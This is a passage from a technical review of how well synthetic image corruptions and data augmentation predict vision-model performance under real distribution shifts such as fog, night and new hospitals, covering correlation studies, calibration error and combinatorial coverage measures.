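Two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and a related benchmark of slowly changing image sequences, averaged 0.702 and 0.650, not necessarily in that order. The new designs improved modestly on the better of the two. The improvement was largest for artistic renditions, where the new designs reached 0.707 and the existing benchmarks 0.565 and 0.437. For ImageNetV2, the existing benchmarks did better, with 0.857 and 0.920 against 0.785, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

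The ImageNetV2 figures are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same photographs. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies controlled for ordinary accuracy. Laugros and colleagues measured the drop from ordinary to shifted accuracy, which removes only part of the effect of ordinary accuracy, because stronger models often lose fewer points. They say their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger network pretrained on web photographs. The sets of models also differ, since Taori and colleagues used ordinary models only to fit the baseline and left them out of the correlation.

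### Real fog, night, rain and snow

None of those real image sets was designed to test weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) covered conditions more relevant to driving. It studied segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather.

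The artificial test used Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C distortions at the middle severity. The real test used ACDC, a labelled set of driving images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The score was mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a category overlap, divided by the total area they together cover, and averaged over the categories.

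The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives an approximate 95% range for each correlation. It assumes 26 independent models, about the number of Cityscapes models the paper lists. Many of these models are variants of the same design, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

| Artificial distortion | Real condition | Correlation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
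| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues concluded from the overall correlation of 0.759 that researchers don't need to collect real images of shifts to compare models. Their results for individual conditions are a good reason to be more careful. For fog, the correlation was only 0.349, which means that artificial fog scores account for about 12% of the variation in real fog scores (0.349²). A developer choosing a model for a foggy region would learn little from them.

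Scores on artificial frost predicted scores on real fog better than scores on artificial fog did. The frost distortion lays a semi-transparent photograph of ice crystals over the picture, and the researchers suggest that it may affect models much as fog does. The two uncertainty ranges overlap, so part of the difference could be chance. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that the name of a transformation is a weak guide to its effect. The snow result also supports this, because artificial snow looks quite different from real snow but scores on it still ranked the models well.

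The weak result for night is less surprising. The standard brightness distortion makes pictures lighter, and even a darkening filter would not add headlights, street lamps or the camera noise that comes with low light. None of the 15 distortions simulates rain.

The study did not control for ordinary accuracy. Its models range from U-Net (2015) to designs from 2023, and newer models are generally better in all conditions. Some of the 0.759 therefore reflects general progress, as in the invented example. Agnihotri and colleagues could check this by fitting a baseline to the models' scores on unaltered Cityscapes images.

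*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the same research group, extends the work to 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors and repeats the claim that artificial corruptions can serve as a proxy for real data. But the group tested the detectors only on artificial corruptions, which leaves the claim unsupported for object detection, the task in which simulated fog failed to improve results on real fog.

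### How all three studies can be right

The studies used different tasks and different real shifts. A distortion may disrupt naming the main object in a photograph more than labelling each pixel of a street scene, or the reverse. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet bring new objects, backgrounds and viewpoints, which no noise or fog filter imitates. ACDC mostly changes the weather and the light, so artificial weather is more likely to resemble it.

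Whether to control for a model's general quality depends on the decision. A company choosing between finished models wants the one that works best in snow, whether because of special training or because it is good at everything, so the raw correlation of 0.867 is useful. An engineer deciding whether to add artificial fog to the training data needs to know whether the augmentation itself helps, apart from the model's general quality. The low correlations that Taori and colleagues found are more relevant to that decision.

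All three studies used ordinary photographs or street scenes. They provide no direct evidence about medical scans or infrared pictures of drivers.

### Newer and larger models

Models pretrained on huge web datasets have widened the gap between scores on generated variation and scores on real data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers, including vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions. Its measure was accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones, so a ratio of 1 means no loss.

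On the ImageNet-C corruptions, vision-language models averaged 0.60 and matching standard models averaged 0.62. On larger visual changes, such as sketches and artistic renditions, the vision-language models averaged 1.00 and the standard models 0.56. An engineer who looked only at the corruption scores would have missed this large gap.

Another comparison in the same study had the opposite result. Models trained partly on unlabelled images scored 0.45 on corruptions, compared with 0.58 for standard models, but both scored 0.59 on the larger changes. However, some of those changes are also artificial, including silhouettes and restyled photographs, and none involves weather, so these results don't show how the models would rank in real fog.

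Effective robustness is also harder to apply to models trained on billions of captioned web pictures, because the baseline β comes from models trained on ImageNet alone. It is unclear which standard models a web-trained model should be compared with. A large ρ, like a high ImageNet-C score, may also come from overlap between training and test data.

A benchmark also needs to produce clearly different scores to rank models reliably. Li and colleagues found that the standard deviation of nine web-trained models' scores averaged about 10 points on common robustness tests, compared with about 27 on LAION-C. When scores are close together, small random differences can change the ranking. LAION-C gives a clearer ranking, but researchers would still have to show that the ranking holds on real roads or in real hospitals.

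*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports that several methods for training vision transformers, a common type of image model, also ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. This is weak evidence because two of the methods had only one training run each on ImageNet-C.

Even with more realistic test images, classifier rankings sometimes depend on the strength of the change. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate 14 changes of weather and style at several strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers. When the generator turned photographs into paintings, one vision transformer did better than its rivals at low strength but worse at high strength. Agnihotri and colleagues used a single severity, so their correlations might be different at another.

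### Why a correct ranking can still be unsafe

Suppose three models score 60, 65 and 70% on artificial data and 35, 38 and 41% on real data. The correlation is exactly 1, and the best model on artificial data is also the best on real data, but the artificial scores are 25, 27 and 29 points too high. A company that required at least 65% on the artificial test would approve a model that is wrong 62% of the time on real data.

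The three points lie on the line

real score = 0.6 × artificial score − 1

The company could use this line to estimate a model's score on real data from its score on the artificial test. A perfect score there would correspond to only 59% on real data. But the company needs real data to fit the line, and the line may not hold for a new type of model, another city or a model trained on the test distortions.

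Two studies found higher scores on generated weather than on real weather. The fog detectors of Mohamed and Huang scored around 0.3 on artificial fog and below 0.07 on real fog. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs and tested it on generated fog, rain and snow. Its accuracy stayed around 95% until the generated weather became fairly strong, and even then it remained above its accuracy on real bad-weather photographs. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in other ways, such as image quality and size. Those differences could reasonably explain the gap without any fault in the generator, but a camera in use will be exposed to them together with the weather.

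The absolute score also depends on how the benchmark's makers filter the generated images. Models look worse than they are if the filter keeps images that no longer show the intended object, and better if it removes too many images. In the makers' labelled sample, a common automatic filter wrongly discarded 36% of the valid images, many of them hard ones, while the makers' own filter discarded 12%.

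Artificial tests can also underrate models. In *What's in Common?* (2025), models that work with both images and text generally did worse on artificial images than on real ones. The artificial scenes contained odd combinations, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. Therefore, no fixed correction, such as subtracting 25 points, can convert a score on artificial images into a score on real ones.

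An experiment in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows that a good score on synthetic data does not guarantee a good score on real data. The researchers first found that a classifier could tell real data from synthetic data with high confidence. They then trained another classifier on synthetic examples with correct labels and real examples with reversed labels. It did badly on real data, and no test on synthetic data alone would have revealed this. Nobody would train a product this way, and with normal training the real and synthetic errors tended to rise and fall together.

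### What a sound test needs

Testing this first requires real examples of each condition, which are scarce. Foggy Driving, a well-known test set, has 101 real images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Larger sets can still have few examples of some objects. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 490 foggy ACDC images that contain 2,134 cars but only 23 buses. If a detector found 20 of those buses, its true detection rate in similar fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 95%.

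The choice of comparison images also matters. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and measured how much worse they did on ACDC. The largest drop was 62.9%, at night. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to weather and light, but the two datasets were also recorded in different countries with different cameras. Testing on ACDC's pictures of the same places in clear conditions would help separate these causes.

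Studies that report a ratio should also report absolute error. Mahin and colleagues divide each detector's average score in bad conditions by its clear-weather score, and call a detector "highly robust" if the result is 0.90 or more. A detector that scored 0.30 in clear weather and 0.27 in bad conditions would be called highly robust despite performing poorly in both. Averaging over fog, rain, snow and night can also hide a failure in one of them.

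Most studies of adverse weather report average precision, which summarises a detector's performance over many confidence thresholds. A car has to act at a particular threshold, and average precision doesn't show how many pedestrians the detector would miss there. The mammography software had a similar problem when its scores moved across a fixed threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes choosing a threshold for each kind of weather, with a statistical limit on the expected share of missed objects, and stating how many false alarms result. A safety test could report both figures.

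A correlation between scores on generated and real data means little unless it is computed across many models. With five detectors, it must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 26, it must exceed about 0.39, and the correlation for artificial fog did not. To show coverage, the set of models must also include pairs trained with and without the augmentation.

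Developers can now run such a test for fog, night, rain and snow. ACDC has no separate category for glare or airborne dust, two of the conditions in the Tesla investigation. CNS-Bench can generate dust and sandstorms, but its comparison with real weather photographs covered only fog, rain and snow. To find out whether dust augmentation works, a developer would first have to collect and label real pictures of dust.

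## Checking whether augmentation has created false confidence

False confidence means believing a model is more robust than evidence from real data supports. Augmentation can lead to it in four ways: the test distortions resemble the training ones, an average score hides poor performance in one condition, a gain in one condition comes with a loss in another, or the model stays confident on images it gets wrong. Experiments show that all four happen, and each takes fairly little work to check for. There is much less evidence that any of them has contributed to a failure on the road or in a hospital.

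A developer's confidence in a model is separate from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate in artificial fog and 60% accurate in real fog. A developer who has seen only the first figure and expects 90% on the road has false confidence. The model may still assign its answers in real fog an average probability of 0.6, which would give fair warning to a developer who checked. If the average is 0.95, the model is overconfident too, and a car that uses these probabilities to decide when to alert the driver will do so too late or not at all.

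### Test distortions that resemble the training ones

Removing a benchmark's own distortions from the training set doesn't remove transformations that have a similar effect under another name. Mintun and colleagues devised a way to measure the resemblance. They trained a classifier with only basic augmentation and used its last hidden layer, which turns an image x into a list of numbers f̂(x), called features. They then described each transformation t by the average change it makes to the features of a sample of images:

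f(t) = E_x [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

The Minimal Sample Distance (MSD) compares an augmentation scheme p_a with a distortion p_c. It is the distance from the distortion's average position to the nearest transformation in a large set A drawn from the scheme:

d_MSD(p_a, p_c) = min_{a∈A} ‖ f(a) − E_{c∼p_c}[f(c)] ‖

In an invented example with two features, motion blur is at (4, 0) and a scheme produces three transformations, at (3, 0), (0, 5) and (−4, 0). The nearest is 1 unit away, so the MSD is 1. The average of the three points is about 4.6 units away, so using it would wrongly suggest that the scheme has little to do with blur. Using the nearest transformation makes sense because networks can learn from rare examples. In one test, training on only the 100 or so AugMix transformations closest to the benchmark gave slightly better accuracy than training on all of AugMix, while training on the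 most distant ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

If augmentations score well on a benchmark because they resemble its distortions, they should score worse on distortions unlike those in the benchmark. The team built 30 new distortions, such as checkerboards and sparkles, and sampled 100,000 combinations of ten. They considered only combinations about as hard as ImageNet-C for a model with basic augmentation, and selected the ten distortions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results.

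The table shows error rates in per cent. The last column gives each method's advantage over basic augmentation on the old and new distortions. The last three methods used ready-made models with different training settings, so their advantages are approximate.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New distortions | Rise | Advantage, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | |
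| AutoAugment (a learned mixture of simple operations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in other styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 3.4 | 5.7 → 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| ANT (noise learned to be as harmful as possible) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 9.3 → 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 4.4 | 11.5 → 6.7 |
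| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 7.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new distortions Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. The new set isn't simply harder, since five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent change, with differences from −3.4 to +1.1 points.

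The choice of distortions still matters a great deal. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for basic augmentation. The MSD can also fail to predict error on brightness and fog, which both matter for driving. Its rank correlation with error was only 0.27 for brightness, and AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error there.

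Later work supports the warning but complicates the explanation. *PRIME* (2021), which introduced a rival augmentation method, used another network to measure the distance between distorted images and the nearest of 100 augmented copies. The median distance (in thousandths) was 6.43 with no augmentation, 2.61 with AugMix and 1.61 with PRIME. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) concludes that AugMix's basic operations cannot by themselves come very close to ImageNet-C. Resemblance may therefore explain less of AugMix's success there than on the small images that Mintun and colleagues used for most of their analysis. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) suggests that it also matters whether some augmented images stay close to the originals. Methods that met this condition beat plain training in overall robustness,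 in tests that included the dissimilar distortions.

Some researchers now report results on both the original and the dissimilar distortions. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, and they left the tested types of noise out of their noise augmentation. They also found that developers can go wrong by relying on a realism score. Restyling some of their generated training images to look like paintings worsened one such score, the Fréchet inception distance, from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1 on one dataset, but those settings gave the best accuracy and robustness.

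Li and colleagues measured the extreme case by training a large model on the exact distortions in LAION-C. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. They did this to show that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, and they advise against training on the benchmark for any other purpose. A high score after such training shows that the model has learned those distortions. The augmentation tool supplied with *MedMNIST-C* (2024) carries the same risk because it uses the benchmark's own distortions.

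Developers can check for false confidence by splitting the distortions as well as the images, tuning the augmentation on one group of distortions and keeping a dissimilar group for the final test. Mintun and colleagues warn that the four extra distortions supplied with ImageNet-C for development resemble the main 15, so tuning on the four and testing on the 15 would not work well as a check.

A final test on real images is still necessary, and its result depends on which images are chosen. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that classifiers often rely on particular frequency patterns, most of which match textures. These models can do well on shifted images that keep the texture, but relying on the same patterns hurts their performance on paintings and other renditions.

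### Averages that hide the worst condition

Suppose a model is 92.5% accurate on fourteen distortions and 55% accurate on fog. Its average is

(14 × 92.5 + 55) / 15 = 90%

A developer who sees only the 90% has no reason to suspect that fog is a problem. If a fifth of the images are foggy where the system is used, its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 92.5 = 85%, which may still seem acceptable. But foggy images then account for 60% of the errors, and those errors all occur on foggy mornings.

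The check is to report the result for each condition separately, with the worst result next to the average. Each result needs its number of test images, because when many conditions have few images, one will look bad by chance.

Testing a model separately in fog and at night still reveals little about how it will perform on a foggy night. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models on single and combined shifts. Combinations were usually harder than single shifts, but when one hard shift was combined with easier ones, the hard one tended to determine the combination's difficulty. A developer short of real data could therefore start with combinations that include the worst single condition.

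### Gains that cost accuracy elsewhere

The best-known example is the 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, which examined why noise training helps with some distortions and hurts with others. Their method treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. For a distortion C and an image X, the change to the image is C(X) − X. With H as a filter that keeps only fine detail, the share of the change that is fine detail is

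‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

This share is large for noise and small for fog and contrast. The team also added one wave pattern at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the error. Noise training made classifiers much less sensitive to fine patterns but more sensitive to the broadest ones. When the added noise contained only the broadest patterns, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

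The effect on CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark of small distorted images, was large. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 96 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 |
| Average of all distortions | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Noise training raised average accuracy by 6 points but lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. The same pattern appeared on full-size ImageNet photographs, where accuracy on fog fell from 57% to 47%.

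The scoring formula affects how visible the loss is. When the usual benchmark score is computed with the ordinary model as the reference instead of AlexNet, noise training scores 98 against the ordinary model's 100, so it looks barely useful. Its error on fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%, and that ratio offsets much of the gain on noise.

The trade-off is not inevitable. AutoAugment improved accuracy on all but one of the distortions, even though the team had removed its brightness and contrast operations. In another experiment, the researchers trained on all but one of the distortions and tested on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on contrast and from 54% to 90% on impulse noise, but it hardly changed on fog and fell by about a point on brightness. The impulse noise result is much better than the one Geirhos and colleagues got with an unfamiliar type of noise, perhaps because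 the training set here included several other kinds of noise.

Jeon and colleagues are also more optimistic, because in their comparison a method that helped with one shift usually helped with others. But a method that usually helps could still make a model worse in the condition that matters to a particular product. Developers should compare the model before and after augmentation in every condition, including ordinary images, and decide in advance how large a loss they would accept.

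### Models that stay confident when they are wrong

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 60% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.6 are correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort N predictions into groups B_m by confidence, and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

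For example, a model might make 80 predictions at a confidence of 0.95 and get 60 right, then make 20 at 0.6 and get 12 right. The first group's accuracy is 0.75, so its gap is 0.20. The second group has no gap, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16.

Augmentation could make overconfidence worse. If artificial fog hides a pedestrian but the label stays, training rewards the model for answering confidently without evidence. AugMix's consistency loss also rewards the model for giving altered images the same probabilities as the original.

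In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly compare their method with other methods, including AugMix. The table's first two rows cover artificial distortions, and the last three cover real shifts. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy: plain → AugMix | ECE: plain → AugMix | ECE after temperature scaling |
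|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1 → 82.5 | 23.5 → 11.0 | 17.2 → 8.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.3 → 14.5 | 25.8 → 22.6 | 36.2 → 12.0 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 86.8 → 71.0 | 12.2 → 17.0 | 6.2 → 8.2 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 77.5 → 49.1 | 15.0 → 22.2 | 3.6 → 3.4 |
| Satellite images, real geographic shift | 52.3 → 27.5 | 41.9 → 48.7 | 5.7 → 3.1 |

AugMix improved the model's accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10-C but worsened both on all three real shifts. A developer who tested only on CIFAR-10-C would see the improvement and miss the decline.

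The result is striking, but it probably reflects this particular setup as much as it reflects augmentation. AugMix also lowered accuracy on the artificially corrupted images in Tiny-ImageNet-C, whereas *A Flat Minima Perspective* found it among the most robust methods on those images. Mixup, which blends two photographs, raised accuracy at the new hospital to 88.3% and cut the ECE to 2.6%.

Temperature scaling, shown in the last column, adjusts the model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. This leaves the predicted class unchanged and makes the model less confident if T is above 1. On the three real shifts, it removed most or all of AugMix's disadvantage in calibration but none in accuracy.

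Developers can also choose T using augmented images, hoping the correction will hold under a real shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that this depends on how well the augmentations match the real shift. They tested 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, four of them medical. The best approach for single models was to fit the correction on ordinary images plus about 10% as many unrelated pictures of textures. This worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. However, it often worsened calibration on ordinary images, and it also tended to worsen calibration when several models were combined.

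#### Low confidence as a safeguard

Many systems are supposed to hand a case over to a person when the model is unsure, which requires more than a low ECE. A model that gives every prediction a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are useless for deciding which predictions a person should check.

*Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard on 16 image models, many of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models were still confident enough to answer nearly every time. Good calibration on clear images did not predict good calibration under cloud. On two of the datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) of models pretrained on satellite or aerial images rose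 from 0.023 on clear images to 0.44 under cloud, while that of general-purpose models rose from 0.024 to 0.25. One correction roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

The clouds were artificial, but the problem also occurs with real shifts. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studied models that decline to answer when unsure, including on tumour slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. It describes these models as "over-confidently wrong" under shift and recommends a separate detector for unfamiliar images.

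Most of these studies show that models become overconfident under shift, but they don't compare models trained with and without augmentation, so they don't show that augmentation is the cause. Some also rely on artificial tests. For example, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) cites driving in bad weather as a reason to improve calibration, but its image tests use CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

To check for false confidence, evaluators can measure expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each real condition, then measure accuracy on the images the model would not hand over. If that accuracy is still low, handing over images doesn't work as a safeguard in that condition.

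### Has false confidence caused a failure?

Augmentation takes little effort and often improves accuracy on real data, as it did for tissue slides and lane detection. Jeon and colleagues found that simple augmentations gave the best overall results among 26 methods, on both synthetic and real-world datasets. Some of the robustness that artificial tests measure is also real. Li and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers on most of their outlandish distortions, which were probably absent from the models' training data. Augmentation creates false confidence only when developers rely on scores from artificial data instead of testing on real data. A developer who trains on artificial fog and then tests on real fog isn't misled, whatever the result.

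*SemSegBench & DetecBench* recommends that substitution, even though it reports weak correlations for fog and brightness. Developers may also never look at the model's probabilities. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on satellite-image models and found that none reported a calibration score.

A record could link such a score to an accident only if it contained the score, a decision based on it, and a failure in a condition the score was supposed to cover. None of the driving, medical and driver-monitoring cases above includes all three. Waymo stated that it had validated its school-bus update but didn't explain how in the filing, and the original fault was in a decision rule. Tesla's late warnings in poor visibility could come from an overconfident model, but the public documents don't include the model's probabilities or list the tests the company relied on. Mintun and colleagues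 describe a driving system that passes the common benchmarks and then fails in glare, but the example is hypothetical.

Experiments therefore strongly support the claim that augmentation can create false confidence, but it is still an inference that this has happened in deployed systems. Tesla's answers to NHTSA could provide some direct evidence if they separate real images from artificial ones and include the test results Tesla had when it released the software.

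## Measuring how much of a known list is covered

A developer with a list of failure causes has four ways to measure how much of it augmentation covers. Counting matched incidents requires only the list and the augmentation inventory. Combination coverage also requires a description of the conditions in each image, and distance measures require the images themselves. Only removal tests show whether an augmentation reduces real errors, but they require labelled real examples and many training runs. The other three measures are mainly useful for finding gaps, because a model can score well on all of them and still fail.

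### Incident-weighted coverage

This measure starts from the coded incident list. For each incident i, set m_i to 1 if the condition has nominal coverage and to 0 otherwise, and choose a weight w_i. Coverage is

C = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i

If every weight is 1, C is the share of incidents with nominal coverage. A stricter figure counts only the incidents with demonstrated coverage.

Take an invented list of 40 incidents:

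| Result of the comparison | Incidents | Those with a death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| A transformation matches, with real-data evidence | 6 | 1 |
| A transformation matches in name only | 8 | 1 |
| Distribution shift with no matching transformation | 7 | 2 |
| Non-shift cause | 9 | 4 |
| Cannot tell | 10 | 2 |

Nominal coverage is 14 of 40 incidents (35%) and demonstrated coverage is 6 of 40 (15%). If each severe incident has a weight of 5 and each other incident a weight of 1, the 14 matched incidents have a weight of 22 out of a total of 80, so nominal coverage falls to 27.5%. Demonstrated coverage falls to 12.5%. The weight of 5 is arbitrary, but a larger one could not push nominal coverage below 20%, because augmentation matches two of the ten severe incidents.

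The "cannot tell" incidents matter more than the weights here:

| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Nominal | Demonstrated | Nominal, weighted | Demonstrated, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not covered | 35% | 15% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Leave out | 47% | 20% | 35% | 16% |
| Count as covered | 60% | 40% | 50% | 35% |

The top and bottom rows are the lowest and highest values that the missing information allows. Leaving out the uncertain incidents gives a single figure in between, but doing so assumes they resemble the rest. That is doubtful if, for example, manufacturers withhold the narrative more often after severe crashes.

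A developer could also leave out the nine non-shift causes, since no change to the images would fix them. Nominal coverage would then be 14 of 21, or 67%. That is a fair measure of the share of identified shifts that augmentation imitates, but it overstates the share of failures that augmentation addresses. Someone who sees only "67% coverage" can't tell which share the developer meant.

The measure is easy to compute, and anyone with the list can check it. Its main weakness is that it has all the gaps of the incident records, which omit prevented crashes. The score can therefore fall when augmentation works well, so it is a poor way to compare two products, or one product before and after an update.

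### Combination coverage

Incident-weighted coverage treats each condition separately, but failures often involve several conditions at once. Software testers have a measure for this. They describe each test by a set of factors, such as weather and time of day, each with a few possible values. The t-way combination coverage of a dataset D is

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

D_t is the set of combinations of t values that occur in the data, and U_t is the set of all possible combinations of t values. With t = 2, the measure counts pairs such as "night and rain".

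Suppose a developer describes driving scenes by five factors (light, precipitation, fog, road type and lens condition), each with three values. There are 10 ways to choose two factors, each with 9 pairs of values, which makes 90 pairs. There are also 10 ways to choose three factors, each with 27 triples of values, which makes 270 triples.

The simplest augmentation recipe changes one factor at a time in a clear daytime scene, so it never produces rain at night. It produces 11 kinds of scene, including the original. For any two factors, these scenes contain 5 of the 9 possible pairs of values: the original pair and four in which only one factor has changed. The recipe therefore covers 50 of the 90 pairs (56%). For any three factors, it covers 7 of the 27 triples, or 70 of 270 in total (26%).

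Eleven well-chosen scenes can cover all 90 pairs, whereas eleven scenes that changed only one factor at a time covered 56% of them. Testers call a set that covers every pair a covering array. The number of scenes in it grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

#### Why pairs and triples

The case for considering only small combinations of factors comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) describes a study of software faults in 15 years of medical device recalls. A single factor caused 65% of the faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. Across several kinds of software, no known failure involved more than six factors.

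Those were faults in conventional software, and a neural network may behave differently. Kuhn's driving example involves four factors: the white side of a trailer, a bright sky behind it, the trailer's height off the ground and its position across the road. A dataset could contain every pair of these conditions without containing all four together.

Even careful testing can leave out many combinations. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, report that hand-made tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered on average 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of combinations of six. A set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software missed some pairs. A driving simulation might include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, for example, but never snow in sunshine, which produces much more glare.

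An overall percentage can hide low coverage for some pairs of factors. In a small example from the same paper, a test set contains 79% of all pairs of values but only half of those for one pair of factors, so the paper also reports the minimum coverage across factor pairs.

Someone must also choose the factors. If the list has no factor for a police officer in the junction, a dataset can reach 100% coverage without any examples of one. They must also divide continuous factors, such as visibility, into ranges. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) studies how to find gaps when the attributes are continuous.

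#### Comparing training data with deployment data

Most possible combinations may never occur where a system is used. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two datasets with each other. If S is the training data and T is the data from the place of use, set-difference coverage is

SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

This is the share of combinations in the deployment data that never occur in the training data. Despite the word "coverage", 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst.

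In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues applied this method to satellite pictures from California, where a network had to tell whether each picture contained an aeroplane. They described each picture by the average and variation of six colour and brightness values, and divided each of these 12 factors into three ranges. Pairing each of the 36 ranges with each of the two labels gives 72 possible pairs. The northern pictures contained 67 of these pairs, 8 of which (12%) were missing from the southern pictures. The southern pictures contained 60, only 1 of which (2%) was missing from the northern pictures.

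A network trained on the southern pictures was 98% accurate in the south but 92% accurate in the north. A network trained on the northern pictures lost no accuracy in the south, although it had about half as many training pictures. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that set-difference coverage could have predicted this result. But two transfers between one pair of regions are weak evidence, since a measure with no predictive value would still be right half the time about which transfer loses more accuracy.

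Ahamed and colleagues also used the measure to choose pictures for retraining. Adding 395 northern pictures with unfamiliar combinations raised accuracy to 96.5%, compared with 94.9% for 395 random ones. Part of this advantage may come from an easier test, because they removed the added pictures from the test set. After the targeted selection, the test set had no pictures with unfamiliar combinations left, while after the random selection it still had most of them.

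Augmentation could also easily inflate the score for the factors in this experiment. A filter that reddens or darkens southern pictures would fill some of the eight gaps without making the scenes any more like northern California.

#### Does it predict error?

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested the measure more thoroughly in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. The four factors were the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position in a map that another network had learned from the images. An image counts as covered if every pair of its factor values occurs in the training data.

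| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

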